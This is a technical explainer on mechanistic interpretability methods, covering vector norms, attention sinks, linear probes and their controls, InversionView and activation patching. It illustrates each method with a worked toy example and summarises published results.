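The link to direct logit attribution makes clear what these norms can establish. Attribution takes the dot product of the answer direction w with the vector a head moves, and divides it by the normalisation scale ρ. A dot product cannot exceed the product of the two lengths, so

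|direct contribution| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖α f(x)‖ / ρ.

If a head moves only a very short vector from a position, that position cannot contribute much directly through that head. A long vector may also contribute nothing, if it is perpendicular to w. Norms also don't show when contributions cancel. Two heads that write +3 and −3 along the same direction each receive a score of 3, although their sum is zero.

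### Multiplying the norm by a logit

*NormXLogit*, a method from Abbasi, Modarres and Pilehvar (2024), adds information about the answer to the embedding norm. It scores each input token by

score(i) = ‖embedding of token i‖ × (the predicted answer's logit, read from the last-layer vector at position i).

The second factor is a logit lens reading at the last layer, except that classification models use their own output layer instead of the unembedding. To test the scores, Abbasi and colleagues removed or masked increasing shares of the highest-ranked tokens and recorded the average fall in the probability of the original prediction, with a larger fall indicating a better ranking.

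| Ranking | Llama 2, sentiment | Llama 2, entailment | Llama 2, question answering | BERT, sentiment | BERT, entailment | BERT, question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.256 | 0.421 | 0.284 | 0.245 | 0.361 | 0.273 |
| Norm only | 0.299 | 0.420 | 0.272 | 0.311 | 0.393 | 0.304 |
| Logit only | 0.341 | 0.518 | 0.378 | 0.364 | 0.566 | 0.394 |
| Product | 0.341 | 0.519 | 0.363 | 0.423 | 0.556 | 0.402 |

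In Llama 2, the norm alone was slightly worse than random on two of the three tasks, and multiplying the logit by the norm did not really help. The multiplication helped more in BERT, mainly on sentiment. DecompX, which tracks each token's contribution through BERT's layers, did better than this product on all three BERT tasks, with scores of 0.574, 0.585 and 0.460.

The norm did best on a sentence-similarity task. The test measured the correlation between a model's outputs and the correct scores after the removals, so a lower correlation meant a better ranking. In the DeBERTa model, ranking by norm alone reduced the correlation to 0.199, compared with 0.423 for the logit and 0.430 for random removal. The norm succeeded because it detects rare words. Abbasi and colleagues explain that these sentence pairs are short and begin alike, and that rarer words towards the end often determine the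 score.

The product also misses whatever the logit lens misses. In the four-position example, the last-layer readings are 0, 0, 3 and 4.5. Position 2 supplies most of the answer, but its reading is 0, so its product is 0 however large the norm of its embedding is.

### Growth from layer to layer

The norm of the residual vector varies with depth for reasons unrelated to the task. In GPT-2 XL, it grows by about 4.5% per layer at ordinary positions. This rate fits best between layers 5 and 41, where the norm grows about 4.9-fold in total. A map of raw norms in this model would show the highest values in late layers whatever the prompt. Other models differ, and in some the norm falls over part of the depth.

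The growth seems to come largely from the weights, since the matrices that the attention heads write through grow at a similar rate. One possible reason is that normalisation makes it hard to erase old information exactly, while writing larger new vectors makes the old ones matter less. For example, a vector of length 5 is 5% as long as a stream vector of length 100. Thirty layers later, the stream vector would have grown to about 375, and the same vector would be 1.3% as long.

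### Why the first token has such a long vector

The differences between positions can be larger still. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) report in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* that residual vectors at the first position are generally more than ten times as long as those elsewhere. In GPT-2 small, the only exceptions are in the first and last layers. Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) found a similar peak at the start token in layers 1 to 30 of Llama 3.1 8B, as described in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*.

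With causal attention, the start token cannot attend to the question that follows it, so its vector is the same whether the answer is "yes" or "no". The vector's norm therefore cannot indicate that it holds the answer.

The length is instead connected with attention sinks, which are positions that receive a lot of attention but contribute little content. A head's attention weights must sum to one, so a head with nothing to copy still has to attend somewhere. Guo and colleagues trained a small transformer on sequences where it had to copy the character before each trigger character. At the triggers, the head attended to the preceding character. Everywhere else it attended to the start token, whose value vector was very short, so the head added almost nothing to the stream. They also found a head in Llama 2 7B that is active on code from GitHub but dormant on Wikipedia text.

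*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* traces how the long vectors arise. In Llama 2 7B, the second layer's MLP writes extreme values into a few coordinates of the first token's vector. These values stay in the residual stream until the MLP in layer 31 of 32 writes nearly opposite values that cancel them. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) similarly reports that such activations appear abruptly in one layer and then keep a stable direction. The vectors for full stops and line breaks can also develop extreme values. After normalisation, the few extreme coordinates dominate, so different tokens with these values end up with almost the same vector. Attention heads can easily distinguish this vector from the rest and direct unused attention to it.

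However, an attention sink does not require a long vector. The same study trained 7-billion-parameter models with different settings and compared each model's largest activations with its sink ratio, a measure of how common attention sinks are.

| Setting | Largest activation | Sink ratio | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3,818 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| Normalisation replaced by a function of each coordinate separately | 153 | 61.0% | 10.0 |
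| No weight decay (a penalty on large weights) | 12,275 | 33.8% | 10.4 |

*Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) proposes that the extreme activations serve to limit gradients during training. Many positions attend to the first token, so gradients concentrate there, and a long vector reduces how much of the gradient passes back through normalisation. An intervention aimed at this mechanism greatly reduced the extreme activations but left the attention sinks in place.

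The first token's vector can still affect predictions without containing anything about the current question. Gao and colleagues replaced residual vectors with approximations from a sparse autoencoder. Relative to the vector's length, the approximation was unusually accurate at the first position, yet the replacement did more harm there than elsewhere. They suggest that the first token's long vector matters mainly for predictions at later positions, which attend to it.

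### What normalisation leaves of length

In most current models, layer normalisation prevents components from reading the length of a residual vector directly. In the four-position example, it would give every vector, including the start token's, a length of √3, or about 1.73.

The same update from a later component still turns a long residual vector less than a short one. Adding 2 to the third coordinate turns the start token's vector by about 9 degrees, but the shorter vector at position 3 by about 32 degrees. This difference doesn't show what information either vector contains.

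### Long vectors in image models

Vision transformers provide the best evidence that a high-norm vector can hold a lot of information. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) examines DINOv2-g, a large model in which a few patch vectors have unusually high norms. A classifier trained to identify what an image showed from one randomly chosen patch vector was much more accurate with high-norm vectors than with ordinary ones. However, the high-norm vectors had lost information about their own part of the image.

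The researchers hypothesize that the model reuses redundant patches to store and process information about the whole image. They therefore added registers, extra tokens that do not correspond to any patch, to hold this information instead. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traces the long vectors to a small set of neurons and notes that these vectors tend to occur at patches in areas such as plain backgrounds. These patches can attend to the entire input, unlike the start token of a language model.

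But a high norm does not reliably identify such storage, even in image models. *Registers Matter for Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026) tested how well an image's class could be predicted from the registers of an image generator. The registers with the highest norms gave the lowest accuracy, about 2%, while some others reached about 90%.

The definition of a "high" norm also matters. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) counts the 2% of vectors with the highest norms in each model as outliers. This makes models with different scales comparable, but it also labels vectors as outliers in a model where no group is clearly separate from the rest. A plot of all the norms would show whether such a group exists.

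### Does length itself carry information?

A vector may be long and informative without its length being the informative part. Klubička and Kelleher (2022), in *Probing with Noise*, separated length from direction. They trained a small neural network to recover properties of a sentence from its vector, and then retrained it on altered vectors:

- To remove length, they gave each vector a random norm and left its direction unchanged.
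- To remove direction, they replaced each vector with a random one of the same norm.
- To remove both, they randomised direction and norm together.

They repeated each training run 50 times and compared 99% confidence intervals. The scores below are areas under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Property | Intact | Random length | Random direction | Both random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
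| Two neighbouring words swapped (BERT) | 0.938 | 0.937 | 0.556 | 0.497 |
| A noun or verb replaced (BERT) | 0.640 | 0.640 | 0.527 | 0.500 |
| Subject singular or plural (BERT) | 0.907 | 0.908 | 0.499 | 0.501 |
| Sentence length (GloVe, fixed word vectors) | 0.948 | 0.938 | 0.548 | 0.500 |

Comparing the last two columns isolates the effect of length. When direction was random, the classifier still detected swapped words slightly better than chance, but it could not when length was random too. Klubička and Kelleher found information in the norm for three of ten properties in BERT and four in GloVe. But randomising length alone hardly reduced the scores, so almost everything the classifier needed was also available from direction.

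These results concern whole sentences, because each vector was an average of the sentence's word vectors. An average is shorter when the vectors in it point in different directions. For example, two perpendicular vectors of length 1 have an average of length 0.71. BERT's sentence vectors tended to be shorter when two words had been swapped. This could mean that the word vectors pointed in more varied directions, even if none of them had changed much in length.

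Researchers could apply the same test at each site in a residual stream. In the four-position example, a classifier given only the vectors' lengths would do no better than chance at any position, because these are the same for both answers.

### A fair comparison of positions

Yamagiwa and Shimodaira found another reason to look beyond raw length in the middle layers of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. In *Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance* (2024), they collected each token's vectors from many contexts and used the identity

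average squared norm = squared norm of the average vector + variance around it.

The left-hand side varied little between tokens. In BERT's sixth layer, it was 494 for "once" and 486 for "winked". But the variance was 254 for "once" and only 81 for "winked", so the vector for "once" depended much more on its context, a difference that the raw norms did not show.

The same identity separates what is constant at a position from what varies with the answer. Applied to the two prompts in the four-position example, it gives:

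| Position | Average squared norm | Constant part | Part that varies with the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 144 | 144 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 1 | 0.25 |

With two prompts, the varying part is the square of half the distance between their vectors. Researchers can therefore measure the distance directly, as ‖h_yes − h_no‖, which is 0, 4, 6 and 1 at the four positions. The two vectors have the same length at each position, so comparing their lengths would not show these differences.

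The prompts must have the same number of tokens so that positions line up, and distances should be compared only within one layer because norms grow with depth. Dividing each vector by its root mean square before subtracting makes the result closer to what the next component receives. In the example, this changes the distances to 0, 3.10, 3.29 and 1.55. Position 3 still has the largest distance, although the model does not use the information there.

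Researchers should also exclude attention sinks, even though their constant part cancels. If a sink's vector is 40 times as long as an ordinary one, a 5% variation in it is twice as long as an ordinary vector. The start token is easy to exclude. Punctuation marks may also be sinks if their norms are many times the layer's median.

Random variation can produce a large distance too. Suppose vectors have 4,096 coordinates, each varying independently between prompts with a standard deviation of 1. The average of 100 "yes" vectors and the average of 100 "no" vectors will be about 9 apart even if no coordinate depends on the answer. A real difference of length 5 would increase the distance only to about 10.3. Splitting the prompts into two halves, calculating the "yes" minus "no" difference in each, and taking the dot product of the two results gives a better estimate of the real difference's squared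 length. The contribution from random variation averages zero, so the dot product averages 5² = 25, with a standard deviation of about 3.

Finally, matched prompts differ in their wording as well as their answer. "Is Paris in France?" and "Is Rome in France?" have different vectors at the city's name from the first layer onwards, before the model has computed anything about France. Replacing "Paris" with "Lyon" changes the city but not the answer. If the vectors at the question mark differ more between Paris and Rome than between Paris and Lyon, across many such sets of cities, the extra distance is likely to reflect the answer.

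## Can a trained probe say where the information is?

Researchers can train a probe to measure how reliably a single vector identifies the answer, which a large distance between average vectors doesn't show. A probe is a small model that predicts a chosen quantity, such as whether the right answer is "yes", from the vector at one site. It can use any direction in the stream, including directions that the unembedding ignores.

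### Training a probe at each site

Researchers run the model on many prompts with known answers and save the vector h at one layer and position for each prompt. The model's own weights stay fixed. For a yes-or-no question, they then look for a weight vector w and a constant b that make

P("yes") = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

high for "yes" prompts and low for "no" prompts. For a numerical quantity, they use linear regression and report R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than the average, and negative for worse ones. They repeat this at every site and test each probe on new prompts. Testing on new prompts is essential, because a probe with 4,096 weights can usually fit 200 prompts perfectly even if their labels are random.

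Suppose many prompts produce the vectors in the four-position example. The last two columns show a linear probe's accuracy on the exact vectors and its accuracy when each coordinate also varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1.

| Position | Coordinate that differs | Does the model use it? | Accuracy | Accuracy with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | No | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | Third (2 or −2) | Yes | 100% | 98% |
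| 3 | Second (3 or −3) | No | 100% | 99.9% |
| 4 | Second (0.5 or −0.5) | Yes | 100% | 69% |

Without noise, the probe decodes the answer perfectly at three positions because it can rescale a small difference as easily as a large one. The model uses the information at only two of these positions. With noise, the probe performs best at the position the model doesn't use.

### Reading the map

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) provide an easy-to-interpret map in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*. They trained a six-layer model to find paths through 16-node trees. Each prompt lists the tree's edges as pairs of tokens, A then B, followed by a goal. The scores below are F1 scores, which penalize both false positives and false negatives, and 1 is perfect.

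| What the probe predicts | From which position | Before layer 1 | After layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The edge from A to B | A | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| The edge from A to B | B | 0.11 | 1.00 |
| The goal | Where the model writes the path | 0.03 | 1.00 |

The first layer must have copied A to B's position rather than the reverse, because B comes later. Probes also recovered pieces of the path at the positions of spare tokens such as commas, with an F1 score of 0.93 after layer 4. Replacing the vectors there had little effect on paths of up to five steps but a significant effect on longer paths, which the model has too few layers to trace at the last position alone.

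Many studies probe one position and compare layers. In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) trained small models to follow a chain of nodes for a given number of steps, and probed the position just before the answer. In a model that applies the same four layers eight times, successive nodes on a four-step chain became decodable a few layers apart, and the answer was decodable by layer 16. An ordinary 32-layer model also solved the task when trained at a lower learning rate, but the nodes after the first became decodable only between layers 26 and 30. The earlier layers may have held these nodes at other positions or in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

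Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, probed Llama 3 8B for signs that a passage contradicted what the model had learned in training. At the last position of the prompt, accuracy was at chance in the early layers, rose from around layer 8 and peaked at about 90% near layer 14. They conclude that the residual stream contains no information about the conflict in the early layers, which is too strong because they probed only the last position. The information might already have been present at positions within the passage.

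### Why high accuracy is weak evidence

A powerful enough decoder can work out an answer the model has not yet computed, and even a single vector may hold enough of the earlier text for this. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues prove in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) that if BERT never gives two sentences the same vectors, the vectors contain exactly as much information about any linguistic property as the sentence itself. In their experiments, BERT's vectors gave more information about parts of speech than the word alone in only five of eleven languages.

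Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can find, however complex it is. If T is the property and R the vector, a probe gives a lower bound on their mutual information:

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − (the probe's average loss).

For a yes-or-no question with equally common answers, the entropy H(T) is 1 bit. If a probe's average loss is 0.3 bits, the vector contains at least 0.7 bits of information about the answer. A probe with a lower loss would raise this bound.

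Using the strongest possible probe is good advice for measuring how much information there is, but not for finding where it is, since a perfect probe might succeed at nearly every site after the question. Results from a limited probe show which sites hold the information in a form that this type of probe can use.

Suppose a question asks whether two cities are in the same country, and there are only two countries. The vector holds the first city's country as 1 or −1 in one coordinate and the second city's country in the same form in another. The answer is "yes" when the signs match. No linear probe can get more than three of the four combinations right. The main reason for preferring linear probes is that a small neural network used as a probe can get all four right by comparing the countries itself, even if the model never compares them.

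Even a linear probe can succeed in every layer if the vector is wide enough. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that a probe using all 4,096 coordinates at the last input token of Chameleon-7B reached its maximum score in every layer. Interventions in the same model had their largest effect at layer 5. A probe restricted to the direction used in those interventions was informative from layer 0 to layer 15, which narrowed the range of layers but did not single out layer 5.

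A model's answer position can also contain information that isn't needed for the answer. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, asked three vision-language models questions with one-word answers, such as whether an image contained a blue sphere. Linear probes on the vectors that produce the answer identified the sphere's size and material, and the colours of other objects, with nearly perfect accuracy.

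### Controls for memorising and computing

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a test of whether a probe is memorising. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the vectors of ELMo, an older language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random, so "dog" might always have tag 12. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

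| Vectors | Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, layer 1 | Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | Linear | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Untrained network | Linear | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

The neural network was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on the real task but far better at memorising random tags. Reducing its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 while barely reducing its accuracy. The choice of measure also changes which layer looks best. Accuracy is higher in layer 1 but selectivity is higher in layer 2, perhaps because probes can identify individual words more easily in layer 1.

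A control task tests only for the shortcut that its random labels allow. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which hidden states will succeed at a task. Success rates differ between positions, so a probe could score well just by recognising the position. To test for this, the paper also trains control probes on labels shuffled within each position. All 50 probes did better than their controls. For yes-or-no questions about cities, the equivalent of Hewitt and Liang's control would give each city a random answer.

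Shuffling labels among unrelated prompts is a weaker test. No probe can predict random labels for prompts it has never seen, so control accuracy stays near chance even for a flexible probe. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffles labels between whole sequences, and its control accuracy stayed within a quarter of a percentage point of the baseline on all three tasks. Sesodia and colleagues also used shuffled labels, so their selectivity is roughly accuracy above chance. This control can detect overlap between training and test data, but not whether the probe is doing the model's computation itself.

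Selectivity depends on the vectors as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on random tags fell substantially when the researchers replaced a trained model with an untrained one. A site can therefore have low selectivity just because its vectors preserve the word's identity.

Two other controls test whether the model had to learn anything for the probe to succeed. One fits the same regression to the raw inputs to check whether the quantity was already a simple function of them. The other probes an untrained network of the same shape. Such a network still computes hundreds of random non-linear combinations of its inputs, and a linear probe can often build the quantity from them. In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025), which studies a network that designs molecules, probes for drug-likeness scored 0.586 on the trained network and 0.581 on an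 untrained one. The paper concludes that its probes give no evidence of what the network had learned.

Finally, researchers need to keep related examples together when they split the data. Sesodia and colleagues asked five questions about each chain and put all five in either the training set or the test set, and Fedzechkina and colleagues did the same with questions about one image. Otherwise a probe could recognise the chain or image and repeat what it had memorised. Testing on longer or harder inputs is even stricter. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, probes for nesting depth ranked such sequences roughly correctly, but their R² was negative because the predicted depths were wrong.

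### Extracting a digit

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, combined several of these controls with a test of what the model uses. They trained 10-layer transformers to find one digit of a number written in another base. Each prompt gives a number N from 0 to 999, a base B from 2 to 30 and a digit position D, where 0 means the last digit. The answer is

⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and mod B means the remainder after dividing by B. For N = 100, B = 16 and D = 1, the quotient N / B^D is 6.25, so the answer is 6. Three models with different random seeds answered 99.83% of questions correctly on average, using combinations of numbers and bases that they had not seen in training.

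Based on the formula, a model might calculate B^D first, then the quotient, then the answer. Darade and Thorat fitted linear probes for each quantity at every position and layer, with layers numbered from 0. They also tried to predict the same quantities directly from N, B and D.

| Quantity | Best site | R² at that site | R² from the raw inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| B^D | The digit that gives D, layer 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
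| N / B^D | The digit that gives D, layer 2 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| N / B^D, rounded down | The digit that gives D, layer 2 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| The answer | An output position, layer 9 | 0.94 | 0.33 |

These results seem to fit the formula well, with the intermediate steps at D's position in early layers and the answer at the output in the last layer. The raw inputs cannot explain them. But the quantities were also substantially decodable in the same networks before training, in some cases almost as well as afterwards. Darade and Thorat measured how far training closed the gap between the untrained network's R² and a perfect score of 1. At D's position, training closed 98% of the gap for B^D but at most 33% for the quotients. For example, raising R² from 0.90 to 0.933 would close 33% of the gap.

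The random split between training and test data may also have raised the probes' scores, because the same bases and digit positions appeared in both sets. The examples for each model contained only ten bases, and therefore only a few dozen different values of B^D. A linear probe on a 384-dimensional vector could learn these values one by one, even if the model had not calculated any powers.

To find out whether the model used the quotients, Darade and Thorat first blocked attention from the output positions to D's position in some layers. Accuracy was 91% when they blocked layers 2 to 9, and 35% when they also blocked layer 1. The output positions therefore rely heavily on information they get from D's position in layer 1. That information could be the quotients or something else, since the quotients were already highly decodable at that stage.

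They then used activation patching, replacing the keys and values that the output positions received from D's position with those from another prompt, the donor. Everything else in the run stayed the same. Each donor differed from the original prompt in only one of the three inputs and had a different answer.

| Input that differed in the donor | Runs that kept the original answer | Runs that gave the donor's answer |
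|---|---|---|
| N | 100% | 0% |
| B | 100% | 0% |
| D | 0% | 99.84% |

Suppose the original prompt has N = 100, B = 16 and D = 1, and the donor has N = 200, so the donor's quotient is 12.5 and its answer is 12. If the output positions took the quotient from D's position, the patched model should answer 12. In every such test, the model kept its original answer. When the donor instead had D = 0, the model almost always switched to the donor's answer, 4 in this example. The output positions therefore take D from this position, but not the quotients that a probe can decode there.

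Darade and Thorat claim only that the route from D's position to the output doesn't carry the quotient. They don't rule out that the model calculates it, because they did not work out what happens at the output positions. A further search found a small set of attention connections that preserved 93.4% accuracy. In this set, N, B and D reached the output mostly by separate routes, which suggests that the model combines them late.

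A test on a larger model also found a gap between what a probe decodes and what affects the output. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) splits a true-or-false probe for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 into SAE features. The features most aligned with the probe and those that most affected the model's answer overlapped by only about 12%. Removing the shared features changed up to 27% of answers, while removing the same number of features found only in the probe-aligned group changed 6%.

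### Why models keep information they don't use

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, explain how training can produce information that doesn't help predict the next token. The information may help at later positions, which can attend back to it (they call this "pre-caching"). It may also be a side effect of using the same weights at every position, so that a calculation useful at one position also happens at others ("circuit sharing").

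Rofin and colleagues tested this on a model trained to predict legal moves in Othello. Probes can recover what is on squares that don't affect which moves are legal next. The researchers split each training update into parts and measured how much each part contributed to the model's representation of these squares. The part from predicting the next move had no clear effect, with a confidence interval from −4.7 to 2.7. Pre-caching had a positive effect (0.6 to 3.1), and circuit sharing had a larger one (2.9 to 9.9). Darade and Thorat suggest a similar explanation for their quotients, since the weights that combine N, B and D at the output also operate at D's position.

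Information can also remain after it has stopped being useful. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on sequences from processes with hidden states and found that the residual stream linearly represents the probabilities an ideal observer would assign to those states (*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*). The LessWrong post *toy transformers may represent belief state geometry* extends this work by adding a random "coin" that affects the sequence for a while and then becomes irrelevant. The coin stayed decodable long after that, although the author had expected the model to discard it. Removing its direction from the stream at that stage did not change the model's accuracy. The removal method did work, since it sharply increased the loss when applied while the coin still mattered.

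Narrowing the residual stream did not by itself make the model lose information about the coin, probably because attention could recover it from the earlier text. When the sequences contained many coins, the narrower models lost information about some of them, starting with the oldest. The post gives no figures for these results, and the models are tiny. Large models have far wider streams, so they may be even less likely to discard old information.

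### Reading a vector without choosing a target

A probe can find only what researchers train it to find. Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024), in *InversionView*, avoid choosing a target by looking for other inputs that produce nearly the same vector. If all these inputs share a property, the vector probably encodes it. If they differ in some other property, the vector encodes that property weakly or not at all. For a vector z, the set of similar inputs is

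{x : D(f(x), z) ≤ ε},

where f(x) is the vector that input x produces at the same type of site, D is a measure of distance and ε is a threshold. There are far too many possible inputs to check, so Huang and colleagues train a second model to generate likely candidates from z. They then run each candidate through the original model and measure its actual distance.

One test of this method used a two-layer model that counts letters. Given the prompt "vvzccvczvvvzvcvc|v:", the model has to answer 8, because "v" occurs eight times before the bar. In one example, the letter to count was "g", which occurred three times. Before the first MLP, the inputs that produced a similar vector at the "g" after the bar all asked about "g", but some contained three and others four. After the MLP, all of them contained three. In the next layer, inputs that asked about different letters but had the same count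 produced similar vectors at the colon. The model had copied the count to the colon, with little of the information about which letter it had counted. Patching confirmed that the model moves the count this way.

InversionView also revealed an unexpected error in a model that adds three-digit numbers. When the model predicts the first digit of the sum, it doesn't consistently account for a carry that starts in the ones column, which explains all of its mistakes on that digit. A researcher using probes would have had to suspect the missing carry in advance.

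In the four-position example, the distance between the "yes" and "no" vectors divided by the length of the "yes" vector is 0, 1.79, 1.90 and 0.89 at the four positions. With the threshold of 0.1 that Huang and colleagues used for letter counting, the similar inputs at each of positions 2, 3 and 4 would all have the same answer. InversionView would therefore point to the same three positions as a probe, including the one that the model ignores.

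Huang and colleagues' method can also miss information that a probe would find. For example, if a vector has a constant part of length 40 and changing the answer moves the vector by 2, the relative distance is only 0.05, so the method would count "yes" and "no" inputs as similar. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that treating every dimension equally may not be the best choice. Their method also requires people to read many generated examples for each site, and the largest model in their tests had 1.5 billion parameters.

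## Which of these places does the model use?

A probe can decode the answer from a vector that has no effect on the model's output. Activation patching directly tests whether a vector affects the output.

The method needs two similar prompts with different answers, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". *PatchLens* (2026) describes the usual procedure. Researchers run the model on the first prompt, the donor, and save its vectors. They then run it on the second prompt, the recipient, and record the output. Finally, they run the recipient prompt again, but replace the vector at one site with the donor's vector from the same site and let the later layers continue from there. If the answer shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", the model uses something in that vector to choose between them.

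The usual measure is recovery, the share of the gap between the two runs that the patch closes:

recovery = (patched − recipient) / (donor − recipient),

where each term is the logit difference in that run. Repeating the experiment at every site gives a map of layers and positions.

In the four-position example, the "yes" prompt is the donor and the "no" prompt is the recipient. Their logit differences are 4.5 and −4.5, so the gap is 9. Replacing the recipient's vector at position 2 with the donor's changes its third coordinate from −2 to 2. The logit difference becomes −0.5 + 2 × (2 + 0) = 3.5, and the recovery is (3.5 + 4.5) / 9 = 8/9. Replacing the vector at position 4 instead gives 0.5 + 2 × (−2 + 0) = −3.5, a recovery of 1/9. Patching position 1 or 3 leaves the logit difference at −4.5, a recovery of 0.

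| Position | Logit lens | Peak count | Norm | Probe accuracy with noise | Direct contribution | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 12 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 2.24 | 98% | 4 | 8/9 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 3.16 | 99.9% | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.12 | 69% | 0.5 | 1/9 |

The logit lens and the probe both score position 3 highest, and the norm is largest at position 1, but neither position affects the answer. The recoveries of eight ninths and one ninth agree exactly with direct logit attribution, which gives 4 and 0.5 out of a total of 4.5. Both this agreement and the recoveries adding up to 1 depend on the later layers being linear. In a real model, recoveries can add up to much more or less than 1, so they are not shares of a total.

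### What differs between the prompts

Patching can reveal only the effects of what differs between the two runs, so *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends choosing that difference deliberately. If the recipient prompt is about the Colosseum, patching from a donor prompt about the Louvre locates information about the landmark, while patching from an Italian translation locates information about the language. Changing "in the city of" to "in the country of" in the donor prompt locates information about what the prompt is asking for.

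Heimersheim and Nanda also compare "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of". The components that make the model expect the name of a country behave alike in both runs, so patching them has no effect, even though the answer depends on them. They suggest using small differences between prompts to explore a model, and a wide range of prompts to confirm a finished explanation.

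Some recoveries of zero result from word order. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave four models pairs of prompts that state whether A and B are true, define C in terms of them, and ask for C. The prompts in each pair differed in one truth value. When the definition of C came before the facts, the vectors at the definition were identical in both runs, because information moves only forward in the text. A recovery of zero there doesn't show whether the model uses the definition.

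Researchers can also make a recipient run without a second prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings of the important words. They then restore one original activation at a time. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compared this approach with matched prompts on 145 pairs of factual statements, patching the MLPs of GPT-2 XL at the last token of the subject. Recovery had a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but the peak nearly disappeared with matched prompts. Across several variants of the experiment, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with matched prompts.

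Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into states it never encounters in ordinary text, which can disrupt its normal mechanisms. They found some evidence for this in GPT-2 small, on sentences where the model has to complete "John gave a book to" with the other person's name. One head in the first layer normally helps by attending from the second "John" to the first. Noise largely removed this attention, and restoring the head's output seemed to make the model worse. On some arithmetic tasks, matched prompts gave a sharper peak than noise did. Zhang and Nanda do not conclude that results from noise are illusory, but they recommend matched prompts because both inputs are then ordinary text.

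Matched prompts reduce the problem of unnatural states but do not remove it, because the patched run still combines a vector from one text with vectors from another. There may be no single text that would produce that combination.

### Restoring or breaking

Researchers can insert vectors from a run where the model answers correctly into a run where it answers incorrectly, to see which ones restore the correct behaviour. They can also do the reverse, to see which ones break it. Heimersheim and Nanda call these methods denoising and noising, and show that the two can identify different components.

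Suppose positions 2 and 3 both hold the value 2 for "yes" and −2 for "no", and the later layers combine the two values in one of the following ways.

| The later layers use | Patching one "yes" value into the "no" run | Patching one "no" value into the "yes" run |
|---|---|---|
| The smaller value | No effect | The answer becomes "no" |
| The larger value | The answer becomes "yes" | No effect |

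If the later layers use the smaller value, "yes" requires both positions, so restoring one is not enough. If they use the larger value, either position is enough, so breaking one has no effect. Every "no effect" in the table is for a position that the model uses, so, contrary to *PatchLens*, an unchanged output does not show that the relevant information was elsewhere. For yes-or-no questions, researchers should therefore patch in both directions, and patch likely positions together as well as separately.

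Restoring can also make one late component look solely responsible for the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. If the recipient prompt is two random words, restoring the head's output does nothing, because the second word is still wrong. Restoring the neuron's output produces "Prize", because the neuron computed that output in a run where both words were right. In a run on "Nobel Peace", breaking the head, the neuron or either word removes the answer.

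*Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (Gupta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in a transformer that predicts values in tables. Among the heads numbered 2, one of three in each layer, restoring the original output had its largest effect in layer 6, while removing the output had its largest effect in layer 0. This comparison changes the kind of intervention as well as its direction, because removing an output is not quite the same as replacing it with one from a matched run.

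Backup components are a more awkward kind of redundancy because they become active only when researchers disrupt something else. In GPT-2 small, certain heads copy the correct name to the output. When researchers disable one of them, a normally inactive head takes over. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that backups replace about 70% of the lost contribution. If a head adds 1 to the correct answer's logit, removing it would lower the logit by only 0.3, so the head would seem less important than it is, though probably not irrelevant.

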